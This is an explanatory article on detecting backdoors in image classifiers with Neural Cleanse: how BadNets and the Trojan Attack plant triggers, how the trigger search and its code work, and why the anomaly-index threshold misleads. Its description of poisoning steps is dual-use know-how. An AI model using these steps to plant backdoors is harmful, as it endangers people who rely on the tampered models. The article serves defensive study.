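# Neural Cleanse and its successors: finding backdoors in image classifiers by trigger optimization and outlier scoring

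## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and what can a defender inspect?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. When a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, the model gives the output the attacker chose, and the rest of the time it works normally. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to check a trained image classifier for backdoors using only the model and some ordinary images. For each class the model can output, the method searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the model assign images from every other class to that one. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, someone has probably tampered with the model. Many later scanners keep this plan but change parts of it.

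### Classifiers, labels and losses

An image classifier takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the names of 2,622 people. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. A neural network computes these probabilities using layers of simple units ("neurons") joined by numerical weights, often millions of them.

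Those weights are learned from correctly labeled images. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss (how fast the loss changes as each weight changes), moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

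The same calculation can instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the pixels. Attackers and scanners both use this gradient to adjust a picture until the model gives it any label they choose.

### How a backdoor gets in

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how little an attacker has to do. Pick a random share of the training images and stamp a small pattern on a copy of each. Relabel the copies with the label that triggered images should get, which is the target label. Then add the copies to the training set and train more or less as usual. In the notation of Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, slightly simplified, training now looks for the weights θ that minimize

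$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\,t\big)$$

where *f* gives the model's probabilities, *L* is the loss, *y* is a correct label, x̃ is a stamped image and *t* is the target label. The second sum is the whole attack. The training algorithm treats it exactly like the first, and a network with capacity to spare can bring both down at once, by classifying clean images correctly and letting the stamp override everything else.

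Gu and colleagues first backdoored a classifier of handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the model gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered images. The attack still worked when only a tenth of the training images contained the trigger. They then backdoored a classifier of US traffic signs and tested it on a photo of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. The model classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

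The standard measure of such an attack is its attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. Guo and colleagues exclude images that truly belong to the target class, because the model would give them that label even without the trigger and counting them would inflate the rate.

The backdoors in the digit experiments changed one digit into one other digit, or every digit into the next one up. Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on BadNets models in which the trigger makes the model assign any image to a single target label. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call this a global trigger in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI. They call a trigger that works only on images of certain classes class-conditional. The basic form of Neural Cleanse searches for global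 triggers. Wang and colleagues used a white square in the bottom right corner, from 4 × 4 pixels on the smallest images to 24 × 24 on the largest, and put it on 10% to 20% of the training images. The attack success rate was above 97% on every task, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.62 percentage points.

The other attack in those first tests is the Trojan Attack, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. Here the attacker never sees the training data. They download a published model, alter it and publish it again. The attack goes as follows:

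- The attacker picks a shape and place for the trigger, such as a square in a corner, and then a neuron inside the network with strong connections to the layer before it. Gradient descent on the pixels inside the shape finds colours that excite this neuron as much as possible. The colours are the trigger.
- Since there are no training images, the attacker makes substitutes. For each label, gradient descent alters a starting picture (for a face recognizer, an average of many faces) until the model assigns that label with high confidence. The results mostly look nothing like the person in question, but they serve for training.
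- The attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output, using every substitute image twice: once plain with its own label, once stamped with the target label.

The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of neuron. When Liu and colleagues picked a random neuron in a face recognizer, they could not generate a trigger that changed its activation, and the finished attack worked on 47.4% of stamped images from the original dataset. With a well-connected neuron, it worked on 91.6%. In their main result for the same recognizer, a trigger covering 7% of the picture succeeded on 95.5% of stamped original images and on all stamped images from an outside collection, while the recognizer's accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

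In BadNets, the attacker chooses an arbitrary pattern that the network must learn to represent during training, whereas the Trojan Attack uses a pattern that already strongly activates part of the network before retraining. A scanner that works on one kind of backdoor may not work on the other, which is a good reason to test it on both.

### What the defender has

Gu and colleagues describe how a user can end up with a backdoored model by paying an outside party to train it, or by downloading a model from a public repository and adapting it. Adapting the model may not remove the backdoor. When they retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign model on Swedish signs, the new model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

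Either way, the person who wants to check the model comes to it after training is over. Wang and colleagues assume that this defender has the finished model with all its weights, a set of correctly labelled clean images, and enough computing power to run and modify the model. The defender has no poisoned images. They do not know the trigger's shape, colour or position, or the target label, or whether there is a backdoor at all. (Later scanners try to manage without gradients or without clean images.)

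This is a demanding but realistic position. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organizations get their models from vendors and open repositories, and often have little or no view of the training data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a government agency that buys a model without the right to see the training set, so the only evidence of a backdoor is whatever it left in the weights. According to the same paper, a low share of poisoned images may be enough to plant a working backdoor and still leave too weak a signal for an outlier test. The first Neural Cleanse tests used 10% to 20%, which presumably made the backdoors easier to detect.

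*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act during training, after training or at runtime, and classes Neural Cleanse as an after-training defence. Runtime defences examine each input as it arrives, and often mistake a model's ordinary uncertainty for the effect of a trigger. Defenders who inspect a model after training can judge it before anyone relies on it.

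A defender can't detect a backdoor by measuring accuracy on clean images, because the attacker has preserved that accuracy. The model's weights have no obvious meaning either. Liu and colleagues suggested checking whether the model's mistakes lean towards the target label, but Wang and colleagues found that this failed consistently on their backdoored traffic-sign model. There are also too many possible triggers to try them all. A 4 × 4 colour patch on a 32 × 32 image can sit in 841 positions, with more than 10^115 possible colourings in each. Neural Cleanse and its relatives therefore use gradients to search for a trigger.

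Wang and colleagues also assume that most labels in the model are free of backdoors, reasoning that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will not risk planting many. This is a plausible guess about how attackers behave, and the method depends heavily on it because it judges each label by comparison with the others.

### Three different questions

"Did the scanner find the backdoor?" can mean several things:

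- Is this model backdoored? The answer is yes or no, and it is enough for a buyer who can simply refuse the model. TrojAI mostly asked its teams for this.
- Which label is the target?
- What is the trigger? A defender who wants to keep the model needs at least a working approximation, in order to filter out triggered inputs or to retrain the model to ignore them.

A scanner can be right on one of these questions and wrong on the next. It can correctly call a model backdoored because it found a suspicious patch for a label the attacker did not target. It can also name the right label and return a patch that causes the misclassification but looks nothing like the attacker's trigger. A detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which question was being tested.

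### Patches that fool clean models

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an unmodified model go wrong. In the classic case, the attacker changes every pixel of one image by an amount too small to see. According to Wang and colleagues, a backdoor differs in two ways. It requires someone to have modified the model, and its trigger works on any image, whereas an adversarial change is made for one image and has no effect on others.

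The second distinction is valid, but the first was already untrue when they wrote, because Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, had made a universal adversarial patch, a single sticker that works on any scene and on models that nobody has tampered with. Brown and colleagues optimized the patch to maximize the average log-probability of a chosen label over many images and over random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch. In their demonstration, a standard classifier labeled an image of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it labeled the image "toaster" with 99% confidence. They argue that a classifier has to give one label to an image that may contain several objects, so it learns in training to go by the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object.

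Searching for a trigger by optimization is nearly the same computation as Brown and colleagues' attack, so it will also find a working patch in a clean model if the patch is allowed to be large enough. Finding a patch that sends every image to one label therefore doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, and a scanner has to judge by how small the patch is or how well it works.

Clean and backdoored models can't always be told apart on that scale. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) took a publicly available, normally trained classifier and found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to one label. For comparison, they showed a planted trigger from a deliberately poisoned model, which covered 4.6%. They call triggers found in normally trained models natural backdoors, and they found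 at least one in each of the 56 such models they examined, though that count includes language models and several kinds of trigger besides patches.

Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI evaluators, report a wider gap. They optimized patches against clean and poisoned traffic-sign models. Large patches succeeded on both. With small patches placed on the sign, about the size of the planted triggers, success rates were very high only on poisoned models, and in many of those cases the optimization had recovered the planted trigger. The planted triggers worked almost every time.

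The two results are less contradictory than they look. The TrojAI models were trained to resist adversarial changes, which may well have removed the easiest natural patches. Tao and colleagues also looked for the worst case in each model, while the TrojAI team measured typical behaviour. A defender with an ordinary downloaded model is probably closer to the situation Tao and colleagues describe.

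### The datasets

Papers on this topic tend to use the same few image collections. The number of labels matters more than usual because Neural Cleanse runs one search per label and then compares the results. It has ten patches to compare on MNIST and thousands on a large face recognizer, which takes correspondingly more computation. The counts for the two smaller face collections are for the versions that Wang and colleagues used.

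| Dataset | What the images show | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, in greyscale | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 |
| PubFig | Faces of public figures | 65 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals, in the standard competition version | 1,000 |
| YouTube Face | Faces from YouTube videos | 1,283 |
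| VGG-Face | Faces; the training data of the recognizer in the Trojan Attack | 2,622 |

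## How does Neural Cleanse reconstruct a trigger for a label?

Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic-sign classifier to assign label *t* to any image with a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner. Overwriting 16 pixels is then enough to change any image's label to *t*, so the smallest patch that works on every image can't be larger than 16 pixels. A defender can search for that patch without knowing anything about the square. Wang and colleagues built Neural Cleanse on this argument. They call the attacker's route into the target label a shortcut, and they look for it by measuring, for each label, the size of the smallest patch that gives every image that label.

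### A bound and a bet

Write δ for the smallest change that sends every image to a given label, and |T| for the size of the planted trigger. The argument then has two halves:

$$\delta_{\text{all}\to t}\;\le\;|T_t|\;\ll\;\min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\text{all}\to i}$$

The first inequality holds for any network and any way of planting the backdoor. The trigger is one of the changes that send every image to *t*, so the smallest such change is at most as large as the trigger.

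The bound requires a trigger that works on every image. A class-conditional trigger gives no bound for the classes it doesn't affect. The trigger must also be something a defender can add to a finished image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) that searches of this kind can find only universal changes to the input, so they miss, for example, semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a feature of the scene itself. Even for an ordinary corner square, the bound is slightly loose. The planted traffic-sign trigger in the first tests worked on 97.4% of test images, but the search requires more than 99%, so it might need a patch a little bigger than the attacker's.

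The second inequality, that labels without a backdoor need a much larger change, is an empirical assumption. Wang and colleagues support it with a picture in which the images lie along a line, with label A at one end and labels B and C further along. In a clean model, a change that sends every image to A must move even the most distant image of C across the boundary. A backdoor adds a second direction, along which every image is close to A. The picture makes the assumption plausible, but it doesn't show how far apart the labels are in a real network.

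This assumption has some experimental support. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites earlier experiments in which models without backdoors needed a larger common change to move more images of one class into another. Whether the change needed to move all of them is larger than a small square depends on the model. The assumption fails for the normally trained classifier in which Tao, Wang and colleagues found a small natural backdoor. Wang and colleagues expect the assumption to be more reliable when there are more labels, because the patches for uninfected labels then tend to be larger.

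### The mask and the pattern

A gradient search needs a description of a patch that can change smoothly. Wang and colleagues use two grids. The mask *m* has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, saying how far the patch overwrites the image there. The pattern Δ has the colours, with three numbers per position for a colour image. Stamping the patch on an image *x* gives a new image *x′*:

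$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where *i* and *j* are the row and column and *c* is the colour channel. Take a dark pixel with value 0.2, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the pattern there is 1 and the mask is 0.75, the new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. With a mask value of 0 the pixel would stay at 0.2, and with a mask value of 1 it would become pure white.

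The planted triggers in the first tests fit this formula with masks made only of 0s and 1s. The search allows fractions so that it can follow a gradient, for example by changing a pixel from 75% to 76% overwritten. There would be no gradient if each pixel had to be entirely in or out of the patch. Each mask value covers all three colour channels, so a 32 × 32 colour image has 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values, for a total of 4,096 unknowns.

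The size of a patch is the L1 norm of its mask, which here is the sum of the mask values. A solid 4 × 4 square has a norm of 16, and the 24 × 24 square on the largest images has a norm of 576. When mask values are fractional, the norm no longer equals the number of pixels changed. For example, 160 pixels with a mask value of 0.1 also have a norm of 16. The norm also doesn't depend on colour, so replacing a white pixel with a slightly duller white adds as much to the norm as replacing it with black.

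### The objective

For a candidate label *t*, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}\;\ell\big(t,\,f(x')\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

*X* is the set of clean images and *f* is the model, whose weights stay fixed. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, so the first term is low when the model gives stamped images a high probability of being *t*. All the images share one mask and one pattern. The second term increases with the size of the mask, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. At λ = 0.01, removing ten fully overwritten pixels from the mask offsets a rise of 0.1 in the average cross-entropy.

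Attacks on clean models had already used a weighted sum like this. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for adversarial examples by minimizing the size of the change plus a constant *c* times a loss. Neural Cleanse weights the size instead, so a small λ has the same effect as a large *c*. In Carlini and Wagner's test on handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with *c* below 0.1. With *c* above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes were larger than necessary. They therefore looked for the smallest *c* that still worked, and Neural Cleanse likewise looks for the largest λ at which the trigger still works.

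### Five pixels

A toy model illustrates what the search measures. It takes five black pixels, each with value 0, and outputs the target label when a weighted sum of the pixels exceeds 1. The pattern is white, with value 1, so applying it to a pixel with mask value *m* changes that pixel's value to *m*.

In the clean version every weight is 0.3, so the mask values must add up to at least 1/0.3, or about 3.33, to reach a sum of 1. Painting three pixels fully and a fourth by one-third meets this minimum, as does painting all five by two-thirds.

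Now an attacker plants a backdoor that raises the first pixel's weight to 1.5. Painting that pixel by 1/1.5, or about 0.67, is now enough, so the norm falls from 3.33 to 0.67. If the attacker's own trigger is the first pixel painted solid white, its norm is 1. The search returns a smaller trigger than the attacker's, so the bound holds.

The toy model also shows why an L1 penalty favours few pixels. Each unit of paint adds the same amount to the L1 norm wherever it goes, so the patch with the smallest norm puts all its paint on the pixel with the most effect and moves to another only when that one is full. A penalty on the squares of the mask values spreads the paint out, because a little paint on an untouched pixel adds almost nothing to the penalty. In the backdoored model, the smallest sum of squares comes from painting the first pixel by 0.57 and each of the other four by 0.11, while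 the L1 solution leaves those four at exactly 0. The L1 penalty favours few pixels only when pixels differ in their effect. In the clean model, all the weights are equal, so the concentrated patch and the spread-out one have the same L1 norm.

If the clean model had a weight of 1.5 on one pixel, perhaps because real images of the target class always have a bright spot there, the search would also return 0.67. The search measures how easy a label is to reach but doesn't identify the cause.

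To show the role of λ in the toy model, we assume that the log-odds of the target label, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) where *p* is its current probability, are ten times the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. Adding paint to a pixel of weight *w* then lowers the cross-entropy at the rate 10*w*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.5, this rate is 1.5 for a clean pixel and 7.5 for the backdoored one. Once λ exceeds 1.5, paint on the clean label's patch adds more to the penalty than it takes off the cross-entropy, so the search shrinks the patch until it stops working. The patch for the infected label keeps working until λ reaches 7.5.

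By the same formula, the pull of the cross-entropy weakens as the attack succeeds. At *p* = 0.99 it is a fiftieth of what it was at 0.5, while the pull of the size penalty stays the same. Carlini and Wagner had encountered a similar problem. They rated cross-entropy the worst of the seven loss functions they tried, which they attributed to the balance between loss and size shifting during the run, so that no fixed constant suited all of it. Neural Cleanse still uses cross-entropy, but adjusts λ during the run.

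### One run of the search

Wang and colleagues solve the problem with the Adam optimizer and adjust λ to keep the success rate above 99%. Their paper describes this briefly, and the working details are in *visualizer.py*, part of the code the first author published (Wang, 2018).

First, the code keeps every mask value between 0 and 1, and every colour within the valid range, by never adjusting them directly. It adjusts an unrestricted number *w* and computes the mask value from it as

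$$m=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w)+1\big)$$

Neural Cleanse computes each mask value from an unrestricted number *w* as (tanh(*w*) + 1)/2, apart from a tiny correction that avoids infinities. A *w* of 0 gives a mask value of 0.5, a *w* of 1 gives 0.88 and a *w* of −3 gives about 0.002. The patch stays valid however large a step the optimizer takes. Carlini and Wagner had used the same method for pixel values, and they explain why clipping out-of-range values is worse. Clipping after each step interferes with optimizers that use momentum. Clipping inside the loss creates flat regions where the gradient is zero, so the optimizer can't bring back a value that has strayed too far.

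The code also undoes any preprocessing, such as subtracting an average colour, before stamping the patch, and then reapplies the preprocessing. An attacker could therefore put the patch on an ordinary image file.

Adam is a form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of each variable's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set that variable's step size. Carlini and Wagner compared it with plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam found them much faster.

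With these pieces in place, the search for one label goes like this:

1. Set λ to 0 and load a starting mask and pattern. At this point size costs nothing, and the search only has to find a patch that works.
2. Take a batch of clean images, stamp them, compute the loss for label *t*, and let Adam update the mask and pattern. Repeat for a fixed number of batches. This counts as one step.
3. Average the attack success rate and the mask norm over the step. If the success rate is at least 99% and the norm is the smallest so far, save this mask and pattern.
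4. When the success rate has stayed at or above 99% for ten steps in a row, switch the penalty on by giving λ its starting value.
5. From then on, multiply λ by 1.5 after every ten successful steps in a row, and divide it by 1.5^1.5, about 1.84, after every ten unsuccessful ones.
6. Stop when 20 steps in a row have failed to shrink the best mask by more than 1%, provided that λ has gone both up and down at least once. Otherwise stop when the allotted steps run out.
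7. Return the smallest mask that met the threshold, with its pattern.

Suppose λ starts at 0.001. Three successful stretches raise it to 0.0015, 0.00225 and then about 0.0034. If the patch is then too small to work, ten unsuccessful steps lower λ to about 0.0018, and the patch can grow back. Two reductions exactly cancel three increases. The search therefore shrinks the patch until it fails, lets it grow, and shrinks it again. The condition in step 6 ensures that the search has found both patches that work and patches that are too small before it stops.

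If no patch reaches 99%, the code returns the mask and pattern it has at the end. The penalty on mask size never turns on in this case, so the mask's norm will probably be large. A large norm makes sense for a label that is hard to reach, but it isn't comparable to the norms of the other labels, which come from patches that reached 99%.

These are the settings in the file:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
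| Size penalty | L1 norm (L2 or none are options) |
| Images per batch | 32 |
| Adam's decay rates for its two running averages | 0.5 and 0.9 |
| Required attack success rate | 99% |
| Steps in a row before λ changes | 10 |
| Factor for raising λ | 1.5 |
| Factor for lowering λ | 1.5^1.5, about 1.84 |
| Steps without progress before stopping | 20 |
| Starting value of λ | None |
| Learning rate | None |
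| Number of steps, and batches per step | None |

Whoever runs the code has to choose the values in the last three rows. According to a comment in the file, the factor for lowering λ is the square root of the factor for raising it, which would be about 1.22, but the code computes 1.84. A stray comma after the 1.5 also turns that default into a one-item list, which the next calculation can't handle, so a user has to supply the factor by hand. The defaults therefore help explain how the method works, but they don't fully record how Wang and colleagues ran their experiments.

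The file also keeps images that truly belong to the target class, which the usual measure of attack success leaves out. With ten equally common labels, a rate of 99% over all images is 98.9% over images from the other nine classes, so the difference is slight.

### Simplified versions

Researchers who use Neural Cleanse as a baseline often run a simpler search under the same name. *DF-LoGiT* (2026), which describes a backdoor attack on vision transformers, fixes λ at 0.01 and runs Adam for 300 iterations per label. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which describes another attack, fixes λ at 0.02 and adds a penalty on masks that aren't smooth. It runs up to 300 iterations, stopping early if the average confidence in the target label reaches 0.99.

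In Wang's code, the penalty first comes on when the search reaches 99% success, and most of the shrinking happens afterwards. A search that stops at 99% relies on the fixed penalty to have shrunk the mask by then, so it may return a mask well above the minimum size. If that happens for the infected label, it narrows the gap between that label's mask and the others, which Neural Cleanse depends on to detect the backdoor. When a recent paper reports that an attack evades Neural Cleanse, it is therefore worth checking which search was used.

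### Repeating it for every label

Most of the computing time comes from running the whole search once for each label. On the YouTube Face model, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics card of the time, or 5.2 hours for 1,283 labels. A full scan of the much larger networks from the Trojan Attack, which have 2,622 labels, could take up to 17 days.

Neural Cleanse also has a faster version, which relies on the search getting a rough answer in its first few iterations and spending the rest on refinement. It first runs all the labels together and ranks them by mask norm after each iteration. This phase stops when successive top-100 lists have shared more than 50 labels for ten iterations in a row. The full search then runs only on the top 100 labels and on 100 others, chosen at random to provide a baseline for the norm. On YouTube Face, the first phase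 took 35 minutes and the second took 44, about 75% less time than searching every label in full. The infected label's rank had mostly settled after 12 iterations.

For this version, Wang's code has an option to apply the penalty from the first step instead of starting λ at 0. Ranking the masks by size after ten iterations would be of little use if the penalty had not yet started to shrink them.

Wang and colleagues suggest looking for class-conditional backdoors by running a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, using only images of the source class. For the 43 traffic signs, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. They think a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the extra computation to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, but they left the details for future work.

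### Why the smallest patch found may not be the smallest there is

The shortcut argument is about the true minimum, which gradient descent may not find. In a convex problem, the loss surface is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads to the bottom. This problem is not convex because its loss surface has many dips, partly because neural networks produce such surfaces and partly because the search multiplies two unknowns, the mask and the pattern.

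Because the mask and the pattern are multiplied together, the search can leave out a useful pixel. Suppose a pixel is black, and painting it white would help the target label a great deal. If the pattern is also black at that position, overwriting the pixel changes nothing, so the size penalty drives its mask value towards 0. With the mask near 0, changing the pattern's colour hardly affects the result, so the gradient moves the colour almost no distance towards white. Starting with λ at 0 presumably helps, since the colours can develop before the size penalty applies.

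Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, plotted the loss surface of Neural Cleanse and found several such dips around the best solution. They also searched ten times for a patch that makes a clean CIFAR-10 classifier label planes as dogs. A large portion of the mask values fell between 0 and 0.1, so the patch was mostly faint. One patch changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels. In the toy model, the L1 penalty sets useless pixels to exactly 0, but here it left most of the image slightly altered.

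Some of the faint pixels helped the patch work. When Tao, Shen and colleagues removed the faintest pixels first, the success rate began to drop quickly at around 150 remaining pixels, many of them still faint. They also cut the Neural Cleanse patches for all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes down to the size of the patches from their own method, and average success fell from 65.5% to 39.8%. They count faint and solid pixels equally, which puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage because it minimizes the sum of the mask values. Still, for the plane-to-dog case, their own search found a patch that changed only 39 pixels and worked on 83% of test images, while the Neural Cleanse patch changed 725 pixels and worked on 66%.

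The 66% suggests another gap between the search and the theory. Tao, Shen and colleagues gave each method 100 images and a threshold of 90% success on them, then measured success on new images. A patch can meet the threshold partly by fitting the particular images used in the search. Wang and colleagues mostly avoided this overfitting by using the full training set in their main experiments. Many defenders won't have that set, but Wang and colleagues report similar detection results with half of the test set.

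Reese and colleagues, summing up several years of such searches in the TrojAI programme, warn that the searches often need careful tuning before they converge to meaningful patterns. If the search gets stuck on the infected label, it returns a trigger whose norm is too large, and the label looks clean. Getting stuck on many clean labels inflates their norms instead, so a clean label where the search happened to do well wrongly stands out.

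### A patch for every label

The search will nearly always return a patch, however well it goes. If every mask value is 1, the patch replaces the whole picture. If the pattern is also an image that the model assigns to label *t*, every stamped input becomes that image and is assigned to *t*. So a patch with perfect success exists for every label that the model ever uses, in clean and backdoored models alike. On a 32 × 32 picture, the mask of this patch has a norm of 1,024, which is the largest possible.

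A scan of the traffic-sign model produces 43 patches, one for each label, and nearly all of them work, so a working patch isn't enough to tell whether its label is infected. The norm of a single patch isn't enough either, because the norm for an uninfected label depends on the image size, the number of labels and how distinctive the classes are. Wang and colleagues therefore compare all 43 norms, using an anomaly index that measures how far the smallest ones fall below the rest.

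## How does the outlier score decide that a trigger is too small?

To compare the mask norms of a model's labels in Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues use the median as the typical norm and the median distance from it as the typical distance.

### The anomaly index

Let *n*₁ to *n*ₖ be the mask norms of a model's *K* labels, and let *M* be their median: the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if *K* is even. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the norms' distances from *M*. A label's anomaly index is its own distance from *M*, divided by 1.4826 times the MAD:

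$$\text{MAD}=\operatorname*{median}_i\,|n_i-M|,\qquad \text{index}_i=\frac{|n_i-M|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

Neural Cleanse flags a label as infected if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2. One flagged label is enough to call the model backdoored, so the smallest norm decides the verdict. An unusually large norm can have a high index too, but the rule ignores it, because a large norm only means that the label is hard to reach. (TABOR, a successor from 2019, replaces the norm with another measure of the trigger.)

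The constant 1.4826 comes from the normal distribution. Half of all normal values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD of a large normal sample is about 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, therefore gives an estimate of the standard deviation. If the trigger norms are normally distributed, an index of 2 means that a norm is about two standard deviations from the median.

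Suppose a scan of a ten-label model returns these norms:

| Mask norm | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54.5 | 5.25 |
| 55 | 11.5 | 1.11 |
| 60 | 6.5 | 0.63 |
| 62 | 4.5 | 0.43 |
| 65 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 68 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 70 | 3.5 | 0.34 |
| 74 | 7.5 | 0.72 |
| 78 | 11.5 | 1.11 |
| 85 | 18.5 | 1.78 |

The two middle norms are 65 and 68, so the median is 66.5. The two middle distances from the median are 6.5 and 7.5, so the MAD is 7, and 1.4826 × 7 is about 10.4. The smallest norm is 54.5 below the median, which gives it an index of 5.25, and Neural Cleanse flags it. The next smallest has an index of 1.11. In this model, any norm below about 45.7 would count as too small.

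### Why medians?

The more usual measure of spread is the standard deviation around the mean. Here the mean is 62.9 and the standard deviation is 20.0, so the norm of 12 is 2.55 standard deviations below the mean, only just past the cutoff of 2. The other nine norms have a standard deviation of 9.4, so including the 12 more than doubles the standard deviation and makes the 12 look less extreme. In a set of ten values, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

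A second small norm makes the mean and standard deviation work even worse. If we change the 55 to 14, the two smallest norms are only 1.85 and 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, so a threshold of 2 misses both. The median and the MAD don't change, and the two labels get indexes of 5.25 and 5.06. Wang and colleagues chose the MAD because it is resilient to multiple outliers, but enough infected labels will shift both the median and the MAD.

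Medians also protect against failed searches. Suppose the search for the last label failed and returned a mask covering a whole 32 × 32 picture, with a norm of 1,024 instead of 85. The standard deviation would jump to about 305, and the infected label would be less than half a standard deviation below the mean. The median and the MAD would again not change. This only works while failures are rare. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis ran Neural Cleanse on models where the search failed for some labels in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2020). They found that the norms from the failed searches skewed the median, and discarded those norms before computing the index.

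### Does an index above 2 mean 95% certainty?

Wang and colleagues write that a label with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. In their results, they take an index above 3 to mean that the model has more than a 99.7% probability of being infected. The percentages don't support either conclusion. Both come from the normal distribution, where about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean and 99.7% within three.

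The 95% is the probability that an ordinary value falls within the limits, not the probability that a value outside them belongs to an infected label, which also depends on how common backdoors are. The 95% also accounts for both ends of the distribution, while Neural Cleanse flags only values below the lower limit. A normally distributed value has a 2.3% chance of falling there.

More importantly, 2.3% is the chance of a false flag for one label, and a scan tests every label. If a clean model's norms are normally distributed, the labels are independent and the spread is known exactly, each label has a 0.977 probability of not being falsely flagged. The probability that none of the *K* labels is falsely flagged is then 0.977<sup>*K*</sup>. These figures are our own arithmetic, and the last column shows the threshold that would keep the chance of any false flag at 5%.

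| Labels | Chance of at least one false flag | Expected false flags | Threshold for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.2 | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 1.0 | 3.04 |
| 65 | 78% | 1.5 | 3.16 |
| 1,283 | Nearly 100% | 29 | 3.94 |

On these assumptions, a threshold of 2 would flag most clean traffic-sign models and nearly every clean YouTube Face model as backdoored. Even an index of 3 is weak evidence when there are 1,283 labels, because a clean model would have one or two labels above 3 by chance.

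Suppose that one in a hundred ten-label models on a public site has a backdoor, and that the scan catches every one of them but also wrongly flags 21% of the clean models. Only about 1 in 22 flagged models would then have a backdoor, even though a defender might read the index as 95% certainty.

### How normal are the norms?

Mask norms are not really normally distributed. They can't fall below zero, and Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that their distribution is asymmetric, but add that later statistical work found the MAD usable on asymmetric data. That may be true for measuring spread, but an index of 2 no longer corresponds to a 2.3% chance.

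A long tail of large norms can make the rule miss backdoors. Suppose the logarithms of the norms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of the norms lie between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. The MAD is then 0.33 times the median, and the cutoff is 3% of the median. With a median of 66.5, Neural Cleanse would flag only masks with a norm below about 2. It would almost never flag a clean model, but it would probably also miss a planted 4 × 4 square. If the MAD is more than about 0.34 times the median, the cutoff drops below zero and the rule can't flag anything. A tail of small norms instead produces extra false flags.

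False flags in actual scans don't closely match the predictions from a normal distribution. In the first tests, Wang and colleagues got 23 false flags on the backdoored YouTube Face model, not far from the expected 29, but none on its clean counterpart. Xiang and colleagues ran four variants of Neural Cleanse on 25 clean CIFAR-10 models, which have ten labels. Each variant wrongly flagged between one and seven of the models, or 4% to 28%, a range that includes the predicted 21%.

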